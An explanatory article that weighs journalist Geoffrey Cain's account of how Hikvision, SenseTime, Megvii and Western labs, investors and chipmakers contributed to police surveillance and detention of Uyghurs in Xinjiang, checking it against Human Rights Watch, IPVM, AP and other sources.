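# Geoffrey Cain on Chinese AI firms and Western complicity in Xinjiang surveillance

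## Cain's account of Xinjiang and the Chinese firms he names

Geoffrey Cain, an American journalist, argues that Chinese technology firms such as Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii built much of the system that police use to watch and detain Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In his view, Western laboratories, investors and suppliers helped those firms and are complicit in the result.

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to Kazakhs, other minorities and about 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose language is close to Turkish. Ethnic riots killed 197 people in its capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and bombings and knife attacks in China followed in 2013 and 2014. The historian Eric Schluessel, in *A Review of “The Perfect Police State” by Geoffrey Cain*, dates the turning point to about 2016, when China's leaders gave up on pacifying the region through economic growth and began to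 treat Islamist extremism as a virus to be cured. The authorities then installed cameras and checkpoints across Xinjiang and sent very large numbers of people to camps, which the government describes as vocational schools. Beijing says it is fighting terrorism and rejects the charge of genocide.

### How Cain worked

Cain came to the subject as a technology writer who had reported from Asia and the Middle East for twelve years and written his first book about Samsung. His second, *The Perfect Police State* (2021), draws on 168 interviews in China, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan between August 2017 and February 2021. He gives these figures in *Techno-Authoritarianism* (2021), his written testimony to a US congressional commission on China, where he calls all 168 interviewees Uyghur and Kazakh refugees, although his own list also includes Western diplomats, Chinese officials and academics. According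 to Schluessel, one Uyghur activist, Abduweli Ayup, introduced Cain to most of the interviewees. This is a normal way to find frightened exiles, but it does not produce a cross-section of the population.

Cain travelled to Kashgar and Urumqi in December 2017, but within three days the authorities detained him and asked him to leave. He later told the podcaster Isabelle Roughol, in *How China perfected the police state*, that he had been working there on a tourist visa, which is illegal. He has not gone back, so for events from 2018 onward he depends on exiles, documents and other people's reporting.

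The book relies mainly on three witnesses. Yusupjan Ahmet, a former informer for China's Ministry of State Security, appears under his own name. "Maysem", a graduate student who spent about a week in detention in late 2016, and "Irfan", a technician, appear under pseudonyms because both fear for relatives in Xinjiang. Cain says that he, a professional fact-checker and another journalist spent three months comparing the testimonies with published accounts, satellite images, company press releases and Chinese-language media. Such checks can reveal a mistake about where a camp is, but they are much less useful for verifying Irfan's account of what he saw in a control room.

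Irfan's story matters most for the argument about companies. In *The Rise of China's State Surveillance Machinery*, an extract from the book, he recounts how a telecoms company in Urumqi hired him in 2007 to set up cameras for the police. His team chose street corners known for robberies and ran cables back to public security buildings. By 2010 and 2011 they understood that software could learn to recognise faces, but they had too little data to match the faces against. The solution, he says, "came from the corporations." From April 2013 his office collected records of who messaged whom on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and in 2015 it was ordered to read the messages too. Software searched them for words such as "bomb" and "gun" and named suspects for reasons Irfan could not follow. That year his managers, wary of having a Uyghur in the room, moved him to a job broadcasting propaganda.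 He fled in 2018.

Irfan's testimony is limited in two ways. In the extract, he discusses his telecoms employer and WeChat data, while the references to SenseTime and Megvii come from Cain. Irfan also left surveillance work before the system at the centre of the book existed.

### The police platform

That system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, police software that pools data on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for investigation or detention. Cain presents it as predictive policing, the use of data to pick out likely criminals before any crime has occurred. He credits his description to former Uyghur technology workers at major Chinese companies, without saying which of them had worked on the IJOP itself. It runs like this:

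1. The platform gathers data, including what police officers type in, camera footage, and criminal and court records. To Roughol Cain added purchases, phone apps and driving routes.
2. A "crude, simple algorithm" looks for correlations in the data and decides who is likely to commit a crime.
3. The platform sends a "bump" or "nudge" to the smartphone of a local officer, who often cannot tell what prompted it.
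4. The officer questions or detains the person, who may end up in a camp.

The triggers could be trivial. Cain's examples include suddenly taking up exercise, entering one's home by the front or the back door, and arriving late at work with the flu.

*China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in May 2019, is a good check on Cain's account. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The app follows the same sequence Cain describes. The central system sends out "investigative missions", and the officer looks into the person and fills in a form, including whether the person seems suspicious and needs further police attention. For people the system flags at a checkpoint, the code lists three responses: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest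 immediately.

Many of the triggers are as ordinary as those Cain describes. Using a phone registered to somebody else or an unusual amount of electricity could prompt a visit. Officers had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. The app treats "often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious, which supports Cain's best-known example almost exactly. His exercise example has weaker support. Officials on home visits ask whether a family owns exercise equipment, but that is different from an alert about a new jogging habit.

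The two accounts differ on how the system works. Cain describes artificial intelligence searching for correlations. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appears to run on simple conditional rules, for example that if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, an officer should investigate. The researchers never logged in or reached the central servers, which they call "largely a black box", so more sophisticated analysis may happen there, though the app does not show it. Cain partly concedes the point, since the technology workers he interviewed told him that the system's inner workings were weak, and he thinks the police did not mind false positives.

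This affects how much blame each company deserves. If simple rules do most of the flagging, that suggests that the volume of data from cameras, checkpoints and home visits matters more than any advance in AI, and that the firms Cain names contributed mainly by supplying the technology used to watch people. Human Rights Watch traced both the platform and the app to subsidiaries of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor that also controls Hikvision.

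### How many people

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a count of detainees, and the estimates in Cain's work and related sources differ by a factor of nearly two. Human Rights Watch in 2019 cited "credible estimates" of up to one million people in the camps, and BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* gave a figure of more than a million. Schluessel writes of about 10 percent of Uyghurs, which comes to 1.1 million. Reviewers of Cain's book attribute to it a figure of 1.5 million by 2017. In his November 2021 testimony, Cain said 1.8 million without giving a source. The estimates may differ partly because some count people held at one moment and others count everyone ever detained. None of them separates people flagged by the IJOP from people local officials chose to fill quotas, so they cannot measure the technology's effect.

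### Hikvision

Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. Cain told Sebastian Strangio of *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, that the system first needed a switch from analogue to digital cameras, led by state-run firms like Hikvision.

The record against Hikvision is the strongest of the three because it shows direct supply, meaning sales to the police or another state security body. *Surveillance Tech Series* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, reports that in 2017 the company entered five partnerships with public security authorities in Xinjiang, worth a total of 1.86 billion yuan ($275 million). The French news agency AFP, carried by Space War, had reached almost the same total from a Chinese industry website. One partnership covered Urumqi and the others covered the counties of Moyu, Pishan,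 Yutian and Luopu.

Conor Healy examines the contract documents in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021), an expert report to the Uyghur Tribunal in London. Healy works for IPVM, an American research and news outlet that covers the surveillance industry and has campaigned hard on this subject. The $46 million Moyu project called for facial recognition cameras at the entrance of each of the county's 967 mosques, and for cameras in re-education centres. The $53 million Pishan project included a surveillance system for the justice bureau's "Transformation Through Education Center". Under these arrangements, Hikvision designs, finances and builds the installation, then operates it before handing it over. The terms ran from 11 to 21 years, according to IPVM research cited in The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they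 use NVIDIA chips* (2023), and Pishan's was due to end in 2040.

Hikvision's equipment also fed the IJOP. Setiwaldi reports a 2017 contract to supply the platform with equipment including "Wi-Fi sniffers", which log the identifying codes of nearby phones. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) cites police files from Shufu County, leaked that year, that describe officers using Hikvision equipment to track a Uyghur man's car. Healy adds that Hikvision is not known to have helped its parent company design the platform.

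In 2019 Hikvision said that it took human rights very seriously and did not know where and how its products were sold or used. That is plausible for cameras sold through dealers, but hard to maintain about a county system that Hikvision had agreed to run for two decades. The company also hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review the contracts. It never published his report, but in a leaked recording he said that the contracts contained "concerning language" about Uyghurs and mosques, which suggested surveillance of groups rather than individual criminals. He nonetheless told the company, "We don't think you were responsible". In 2023 Hikvision maintained that it had not entered the five contracts with the intent to commit abuses, a narrower claim than its earlier one that it did not know how its products were used.

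Hikvision's statements about ethnic detection have held up less well. In 2019 its Chinese website advertised a camera as able to identify Uyghurs. By July 2022 the company said it had stopped fitting such software, yet a December 2022 contract on the southern island of Hainan specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration". Setiwaldi writes that Hikvision signed this contract, but The China Project amended its story to say the $6 million award had not gone to Hikvision directly, so the contract is evidence more about the product than about who sold it.

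In December 2024 Hikvision told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it had ended its contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang, Reuters (2024) reported. Biometric Update lists the five subsidiaries involved, and their names match Urumqi and the four counties. The US government had put those subsidiaries on a trade blacklist the year before. Hikvision therefore no longer has the five projects in 2026, though ending the contracts does not by itself remove any cameras. It is also a member of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code on human rights and other matters, which Hikvision (2025) says it joined in 2024.

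### SenseTime

SenseTime grew out of a research project at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and became a company in 2014. It became known for facial recognition, and *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (Barrett, 2018) reports that more than 40 city police forces across China had bought its surveillance systems. Cain told Strangio that SenseTime and Megvii, along with Microsoft and Amazon, led the second advance the police needed, which was software that learns to recognise faces and voices from large amounts of data. In his testimony, he goes further and lists both Chinese firms among those whose technologies went into the Xinjiang dragnet.

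SenseTime's clearest tie to the region was a joint venture with Leon Technology, a Xinjiang company that supplied the local government with security and surveillance systems. In 2017, Leon and the camera maker Dahua won a $61 million surveillance project in Qiemo County that included Wi-Fi sniffers, according to Healy. The project links Leon to the police but does not show which SenseTime software, if any, ran there.

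SenseTime left its joint ventures in Xinjiang in 2019. It did so by selling stakes in Leon and in SenseNets, a maker of crowd-analysis software, according to an August article in Fortune (2021). A December article in Fortune (2021) reports that the Leon stake was 51 percent and that SenseTime sold it six months before being blacklisted by the US in October 2019. The wording doesn't make clear whether the stake was in Leon itself or in the two companies' joint venture.

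In July 2019, about three months after that sale, SenseTime filed a patent application for software that sorts faces by attributes including "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown". The application gives the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. Healy explains that matching a face to a name and assigning a face to an ethnic group are separate products, and that to build the second, someone has to collect thousands of Uyghur faces and label them by hand. A patent proves only that a company had an idea and wanted to own it. But police in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all outside Xinjiang, issued tenders for software that could distinguish Uyghurs from other people.

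SenseTime told the *New York Times* in 2019 that it had no knowledge of anyone using its technology to profile Uyghurs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). When the US imposed further sanctions in December 2021, the company called the accusations "unfounded" and blamed geopolitical tension, in a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime says the US has ‘a fundamental misperception’ of the company*. Neither reply addresses the patent. The company now presents itself as a maker of general AI, and its news page promotes an office assistant called Raccoon Work and models that interpret and generate images.

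### Megvii

Three graduates of Tsinghua University founded Megvii in Beijing in 2011. Its main product, Face++, lets developers add facial recognition to their programs, and people in China use it to unlock phones, pay bills and prove their identity at banks and stations. The police use it too, and Barrett reported that it had become part of Skynet, the national network of police cameras. Cain places Megvii in an "emergent ecosystem" that built the tools for watching a population, and emphasizes the scientists who joined it from Microsoft.

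In 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that the IJOP police app used Megvii's Face++ to check faces against identity photographs, but it corrected the report a few weeks later, in early June according to Bloomberg. Megvii had denied any relationship with the platform, then provided access logs that it said showed the Face++ account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch looked again and agreed. Its *Corrections* page says that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and was inoperable, and that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app the group examined. Before the correction, Megvii had acknowledged a Face++ licence with CETC, the IJOP's builder, but apparently for a purpose unrelated to the IJOP. According to a Bloomberg story in the Press Herald, the licence was for online government services such as paying bills.

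The evidence that has held up is a test report that IPVM found on the website of Huawei, China's largest technology company. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (IPVM, 2020) describes the report, which is dated 8 January 2018 and marked confidential. The two companies had checked that Megvii's facial recognition worked with Huawei's servers, cameras and cloud software. The "basic functions" that Megvii's software passed included a "Uyghur alert". Huawei deleted the file after IPVM asked about it, and replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record.

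Megvii's answer is hard to reconcile with the document and with a June 2019 patent application in which, Healy found, Megvii described sorting faces into Uyghur and non-Uyghur and connecting the software to police systems. Huawei's answer may well be true. The report names no customer or city, so it shows that the alarm existed and worked in a test, but not whether any officer in Xinjiang ever received one. All of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2020, so it is a poor guide to what Megvii sells in 2026.

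### The book as evidence

Schluessel, who teaches modern Chinese history at George Washington University, values the book for its insiders: a man who helped build the surveillance system, a former spy, and a student who went through the camps. He also credits Cain with restraint about motive, since Cain names no mastermind and shows officials and executives stumbling from one bad decision to the next. Schluessel finds the account of the data most persuasive. Neighbourhood monitors reported on people's habits, officials with quotas pressed the monitors for suspects, and the IJOP was trained on the result. A system trained that way would reproduce the prejudices of the people who supplied its data. This is fairly consistent with the simple rules that Human Rights Watch found, since in both accounts people make the judgements before the software runs.

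Tom Miller was harsher in The Spectator's *The US tech companies behind China’s mass surveillance*. He thinks Cain has little experience of China and that it shows. For example, Cain writes that China completed its "project of national revival" in 2020, though the official target is 2049. Miller also points out that foreign correspondents and researchers had already documented most of the horrors, and that Cain relies heavily on their work. He still found the book absorbing and thought its real value was in tying the separate threads together. A third reviewer, for Asia Times, recommended the book but admitted that the order of events was often confusing.

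Miller's objection about earlier reporting most weakens the book as evidence on companies. Where Cain repeats what IPVM or Human Rights Watch had already found, his account is not independent confirmation, and readers who treat it as such will overestimate the strength of the case. His errors about Chinese politics matter less here because the facts about Hikvision's contracts don't depend on them.

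Cain's spoken accounts need more caution than his written ones. In the book extract, an executive at Sesame Credit, a commercial credit-scoring service, tells a Chinese magazine that someone who often buys nappies is probably a responsible parent, and that someone who plays video games ten hours a day is idle. In the interview with Roughol, Cain uses the same two examples to describe what raises or lowers a Uyghur woman's trustworthiness ranking with the government in Xinjiang.

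## Western laboratories, universities and investors

A company that makes facial recognition software for the police needs trained engineers, methods for them to build on, and money to pay them before it has customers. All of this can come from people who never deal with the police. Engineers take what they learned at a foreign laboratory to their next employer, and anyone who can read a published method can use it. Investment is the least specific kind of help, because money meant for software that unlocks phones also pays for research that the same company can use in a police system. Such support is indirect, meaning that the training, research, investment or parts reach the police only through another firm or institution.

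Blame is harder to assign to laboratories and investors than to Hikvision, whose contracts named mosques and re-education centres. Laboratories and investors have usually signed no such contracts, so their responsibility depends on what they could have known at the time and whether the Chinese firm would have managed without them. Elizabeth Lynch, who edits the website China Law & Policy, gives an example in Commonweal. IBM developed the idea of the "smart city" and in 2009 sent representatives to promote it in China. CETC, the state contractor behind the IJOP, took an interest and built a data platform in Hangzhou. According to Lynch, police now use the same platform to round up Uyghurs in Xinjiang. She asks whether and how IBM should be held responsible, but does not answer.

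### Microsoft Research Asia and its alumni

Cain's main example is Microsoft Research Asia, the research laboratory that Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998 as Microsoft Research China. In an essay, The Dispatch's *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create*, he argues that it "trained the developers behind the Chinese Communist Party’s digital surveillance tools". He names three of its former researchers:

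- Sun Jian became chief scientist of Megvii.
- Tang Xiao'ou made his fortune from SenseTime.
- Li Shipeng, a founding member of the laboratory, went on to head AI research at iFlytek, a voice recognition company that the US has also sanctioned.

Cain (2023) made the same case in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism*, and called the laboratory a "training ground for China’s AI elites".

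The evidence is strongest for Sun's career, since a research paper from December 2015 lists him at Microsoft, which fits Cain's account that he moved to Megvii after that year's work. *Microsoft retreats in China*, a 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, gives some support to Tang's link to the laboratory, as it lists senior leaders at SenseTime among the alumni. But SenseTime began as a university project, so Microsoft is only partly responsible for the company. Cain does not say when Tang or Li worked at the laboratory, so it is hard to tell how much of their expertise they acquired there.

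He also chose the three from a very large pool. Miller's review in The Spectator repeats a figure of more than 5,000 AI researchers trained at the laboratory, and Reuters also found alumni at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. A laboratory that trained so many of a country's researchers will have alumni at most of that country's leading AI firms, including those that sell to the police. The three careers are good evidence that Microsoft mattered to Chinese AI, but much weaker evidence that it mattered to Xinjiang in particular.

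Cain emphasizes the laboratory's nickname, the new "Whampoa Military Academy", after the school that trained some of China's best-known commanders. He treats it as a sign of success at "military training", but it could just as plausibly be a compliment to a place whose graduates went on to leading positions.

### What ResNet was

Cain also credits the laboratory with a technical breakthrough, ResNet, which Sun's team produced in 2015. In the extract from his book, he calls it "a new AI-powered facial recognition system" with 152 layers that beat Google and others at identifying faces. The original paper describes something more general than a facial recognition system.

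*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) is about training deeper neural networks to recognise images of any kind. Such a network passes a picture through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before, and the last layer picks a category. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, an ordinary network with 18 layers misclassified 27.9 percent of images, and one with 34 layers misclassified 28.5 percent. The deeper network also did worse on the pictures it had trained on, so memorisation was not the cause. Extra layers should have helped, or at worst made no difference, since they could simply copy their input, but the training procedure apparently had difficulty finding even that solution.

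The remedy was the shortcut connection, which carries the input of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output. If the input is *x* and the layers compute *F*(*x*), the block passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*. The layers then have to learn only a correction to the input, and where none is needed, training can push *F*(*x*) towards zero. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0 percent, and adding layers began to improve accuracy. Kaiming He and colleagues went on to build a network with 152 layers. Their competition entry combined six networks, and the right category was missing from its five best guesses for 3.57 percent of test images, compared with 6.66 percent for Google's entry a year earlier.

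Cain is right that ResNet beat Google but wrong about the task, because the competitions were about classifying photographs and finding objects in them. A face recognition system also needs a large stock of labelled faces and a way of comparing one face with another, and ResNet provided neither. Megvii very likely still used the idea, since Kaiming He and his colleagues expected it to work on other vision problems, and face recognition is one of them.

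The bigger difficulty for Cain's argument is that the Microsoft researchers published ResNet. They also pointed out that programmers could build such networks with common software libraries. Megvii therefore got the method at the same time as its American competitors and everyone else working on images, whether or not it hired Sun. The laboratory contributed to image recognition everywhere, which is very different from enabling surveillance in Xinjiang in particular. Another team published "highway networks" in the same year, with shortcuts that open and close, although it had not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers. Something like ResNet would probably have arrived without Microsoft, perhaps somewhat later. Moreover, Irfan's surveillance team in Urumqi had lacked data, which ResNet did not provide.

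Publication does less to excuse the hiring of Sun. Someone who has spent years training deep networks knows things that papers leave out, and Megvii gained that knowledge by hiring him. So the argument about alumni seems stronger to me than the argument about ResNet, although it rests on a researcher's own choice of employer.

### Papers with a military university

In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had worked with researchers from China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission. Coda Story counted at least three joint papers within about a year, on subjects including facial analysis and machine reading. Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin told Coda Story that the methods "could very well be contributing" to the crackdown in Xinjiang, but she did not identify a system that used them.

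Cain singles out one paper, which he says described a way to map a person's surroundings by analysing the face, and he calls its use for surveillance "self-evident". That use is less evident than he claims, because the method as he describes it works out where a person is standing rather than who the person is. A better objection is that a company that writes papers with a military university helps to train that university's researchers, whatever the papers are about.

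Microsoft replied that its researchers do fundamental research with scholars from around the world and comply with US and local law. Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing* carries a fuller version of the statement, in which the company added that it publishes the research "so that everyone can benefit from our work". This is a fair answer to the charge of secret help, but people who write software for the police can also use published research. Chinese researchers may also benefit more than Western ones. Jeff Ding, an Oxford researcher on Chinese AI, observed that most Chinese researchers read English and that foreign work quickly appears in Chinese, while little Chinese work is translated.

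### Start-ups and the laboratory today

Microsoft had closer ties to Xinjiang's police through its programmes for start-ups, and here the evidence comes from people other than Cain. Chiu (2024), in *Chinese startups supported by Microsoft and Google incubator programs worked with police*, reported on them for the news site Rest of World. Cota, Elkins and colleagues, in *China’s Technogenocide*, a student report from the Jackson School of Global Affairs, give details of two companies:

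- DeepGlint, a facial recognition firm, built a joint laboratory with the Urumqi Public Security Bureau and counted the Urumqi police as its top customer. Microsoft supported it through an incubator.
- Hydata, a technical support unit for the Xinjiang police, set up an incubator with Microsoft in Hangzhou and received office space, mentoring and cloud computing credits.

This support is still indirect, but Microsoft is only one step removed from the police, and checking each firm's customer list might have revealed the problem. Cota and colleagues do not say when Microsoft took on DeepGlint, so it is unclear whether the firm was already working for the Urumqi police.

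When the magazine that published Cain's essay asked Microsoft about its Chinese partnerships in general, the company said it "fully complies with U.S. laws", including export controls and sanctions, according to The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US lawmakers in 2023 that the company does no research in China on sensitive technologies such as quantum computing.

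The laboratory remains open. TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) summarised a June 2023 *Financial Times* report that Microsoft was seeking visas to move some of its leading AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. The reported move would have affected only 20 to 40 people. The laboratory denied that it was leaving China, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023). Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page still lists Beijing and Shanghai, alongside Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

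Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided to relocate some of its best people instead, according to Reuters' sources. In 2024 the company offered 1,000 top engineers in China a move to the US or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology firms. One argument against closing the laboratory is that it could send more trained people to the companies Cain is worried about.

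### Universities

The recent case against Western universities also comes mainly from people other than Cain. In December 2025 the research firm Strategy Risks published a study of two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). According to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the two have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. SAIRI's partners include MIT, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley.

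SAIRI has the clearer connection to Xinjiang. Its director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from CETC, and the institute works with China's Ministry of Public Security, SenseTime and iFlytek. Its papers list the US National Science Foundation as a funder 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Strategy Risks explains that funders' checks miss the Chinese laboratory because it is rarely the named recipient of a grant, but it still gains the knowledge through co-authorship.

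Some of the projects are much closer to surveillance than others. Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with Zhejiang Lab on tracking several people at once through a crowd. The University of Bath listed the same laboratory as a partner in a $13 million British-funded programme that, according to Strategy Risks, focused on recognising people by how they walk. The study also includes medical imaging research at Stanford because its techniques could extend to identifying people, but by that standard almost any work on images would qualify. Strategy Risks concedes something like this in a passage quoted in NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*, saying that the risk comes from the laboratories' ties to state defence bodies and "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". Strategy Risks has shown that Western academics work with institutions close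 to the builders of the IJOP, but it has not traced a joint paper to a police system in Xinjiang.

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, similarly identified several cases in which research funded by the US Defense Department involved organisations with documented roles in human rights abuses or mass surveillance. Cota and colleagues cite a count by the intelligence firm Strider Technologies of more than 100,000 collaborations since 2017 between researchers at US organisations and institutes tied to the Chinese military. That count includes subjects far from policing, such as anti-jamming communications, so it is a poor measure of help with surveillance in Xinjiang.

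### Investors who chose their companies

Qualcomm, the San Diego chip company, chose to invest in SenseTime through its venture arm, which joined a $620 million funding round in May 2018 that valued SenseTime at more than $4.5 billion, Fortune (2018) reported. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) counted at least 13 investments by Qualcomm Ventures in Chinese AI between 2015 and 2021, including the one in SenseTime. Cain also mentions the SenseTime stake in his book. None of these accounts gives Qualcomm's share of the round.

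Anyone investing in 2018 could have found out that SenseTime worked for the police. Its chief executive said in April of that year that about 30 percent of its clients were "government-related", and its marketing advertised a "face recognition surveillance platform". One private equity investor in SenseTime told Mac (2019), in *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China’s Surveillance State*, an investigation for BuzzFeed News, that his firm had weighed the human rights issues and invested anyway. He considered work with the government a given: "If you don’t work with them, you’ll no longer have a business." Investors who knew about the police work did not necessarily know about Xinjiang, but they had enough reason to ask about it.

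Cain's example for Sequoia Capital, the Californian venture firm, is weaker. He told the Senate subcommittee that its China business had been core to building the country's AI industry, and cited a reported $22 billion stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That figure was the stake's value; Sequoia had invested about $1.4 billion, according to Deer Park Tribune's *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI*. More importantly, Cain's complaint about ByteDance in the same testimony was that a Communist Party committee inside the company could access its users' data, which has little to do with surveillance or detention in Xinjiang. DeepGlint would have been a better example, since Cota and colleagues report that Sequoia funded it too. Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it was splitting off its Chinese arm. The new firm, HongShan, still had American investors in February 2024, according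 to World Trade Scanner's *American Firms Invested $1 Billion in Chinese Chips, Lawmakers Find* (2024).

The broadest figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which investigated Sequoia's China business, Qualcomm Ventures, GGV Capital, GSR Ventures and Walden International. It found that the five had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese critical technology, including more than $1.9 billion in AI companies that it says support human rights abuses or the military. If the $1.9 billion includes Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, that investment accounts for almost three quarters of it. The internal memos the committee found in some cases are more damaging than these totals, because they cited a company's support for the surveillance state, or for China's technological ambitions, as a reason to invest. Reuters' *US lawmakers accuse VC firms of funding Chinese military-linked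 firms* carried no reply from the firms because Reuters could not reach them.

SenseTime and Megvii would probably have found most of the money elsewhere. Alibaba and Singapore's state investment firm had led a SenseTime round of similar size months before Qualcomm's, and the Bank of China's private equity arm backed Megvii. Research summarised in the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023) found that most investment in Chinese AI companies comes from Chinese investors. The House committee argues that American firms also brought expertise and credibility, which are harder to replace than cash.

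### Pension funds and endowments

Mac identified six universities and at least 19 public pension plans or retirement systems with an indirect interest in SenseTime or Megvii through venture firms. They were limited partners, meaning that they committed money to a fund and its managers chose the investments. The table gives the full size of each funding round, from all investors, because the institutions' own shares are unknown.

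| Fund manager that chose the company | Company and round | Institutions with money in the manager's funds |
|---|---|---|
| IDG Capital | SenseTime, $10 million, 2014 | University of Michigan, Rockefeller Foundation |
| Qiming Venture Partners | Megvii, $100 million, late 2016 | Princeton, Duke and MIT endowments |
| Silver Lake | SenseTime, $620 million, May 2018 | 14 public pension plans, including California's CalPERS |
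| GGV Capital | Megvii, $750 million, early 2019 | University of Texas System, Northwestern University, Oregon State Treasury |

How much blame each investor bears depends partly on when it invested. IDG and Qiming made these investments before the mass detentions began in 2017, while GGV joined its round after the camps had become international news.

Princeton told Mac that as a limited partner it has no control over an outside manager's decisions. That is true of individual investments, but Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, explained that limited partners can shape a fund's overall portfolio when they negotiate the agreement. Another investor said that some contracts rule out firearms or gambling, but had never seen one that dealt with human rights. The institutions could therefore have asked for a human rights clause, though apparently this was not customary.

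Once Mac had contacted the investors, they could no longer claim ignorance. Only the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association said on the record that it would evaluate its exposure. Qiming's founding managing partner said the firm had already sold nearly all of its Megvii stake. According to BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech*, Senator Marco Rubio, who had called Microsoft complicit over the military papers, demanded an end to American financing of Chinese abuses but did not directly address his own state's pension fund, which had money in Silver Lake.

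Mac's article appeared days before Human Rights Watch corrected its finding about Megvii and the IJOP app, so part of what he had put to the investors about Megvii was wrong. The claims about SenseTime were better supported, because current and former employees of Infinova, a New Jersey camera maker, confirmed that their company had used SenseTime's software in surveillance systems in Xinjiang. Pension savers with money in Silver Lake therefore had a small stake they had not chosen in SenseTime, whose software had reached the region, while those with money in GGV had a similar stake in Megvii, whose role there was much less certain.

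## Western chips, software and DNA equipment

Equipment is usually easier to trace than training or money, because a police force buying a server has to write down what it needs and find a seller. Cain's main examples are the Intel and Nvidia chips in Chinese surveillance systems and the DNA equipment that Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts biotechnology company, sold in Xinjiang. In an interview excerpted in The Federalist's *How Communist China Uses Big Tech To Aid Its Oppressive Surveillance State*, he also attributes "some complacency" to numerous American firms, even those with no direct part in the system, a description that now looks too mild for several companies.

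The main reason is a three-year investigation that the Associated Press (AP) published in September 2025. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) lists its sources: more than 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft, a Shanghai surveillance company; thousands of pages of classified papers from a Chinese military contractor; over 4,000 procurement bids from the magazine ChinaFile; and interviews with more than 100 people. Three outside experts judged the classified papers authentic. For the Landasoft emails, readers have to rely on the AP's own checks, which included searching phone numbers and comparing the contents with public records. Anonymous intermediaries supplied both leaks, and most of the Chinese insiders also spoke anonymously. The series won a Pulitzer Prize for international reporting in May 2026 (UChicago News, *UChicago alumni earn Pulitzer Prizes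 for international, local and national reporting*, 2026).

### Chips

Recognising faces in live video takes an enormous number of simple calculations at once, which suits Nvidia's graphics processors. According to Miller's summary in The Spectator, Cain writes in his book that Chinese surveillance firms relied on Nvidia and Intel for their chips.

Cain (2026) went further in an April 2026 article, *How the West is empowering China's war machine*, which describes the advanced Nvidia processors that Washington has restricted since 2022 as hardware "allegedly used to power the surveillance systems" that helped Beijing intern more than a million Uyghurs. The dates don't fit this description well. Mass detention began in 2017, and the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020, according to Kondi (2026) in *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the Washington research group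 C4ADS. Any Nvidia chips used in the internment were so mostly older models, which the 2022 rules came too late to stop. Nvidia's reply in Cain's article, that it "does not provide any service or support for such systems", is about smuggled computers and doesn't address the Uyghurs.

The *New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang since it opened in 2016. Both companies said they were unaware of what they called misuse of their technology, according to the copy of the article in SemiWiki's *China's surveillance state sucks up data*. The centre's computer ranked 221st in the world in 2018, and new chips helped lift it to 135th in November 2019. Chinese security forces run two data centres next door, and six prisons and re-education centres are nearby, according to another passage reproduced by Low (2020).

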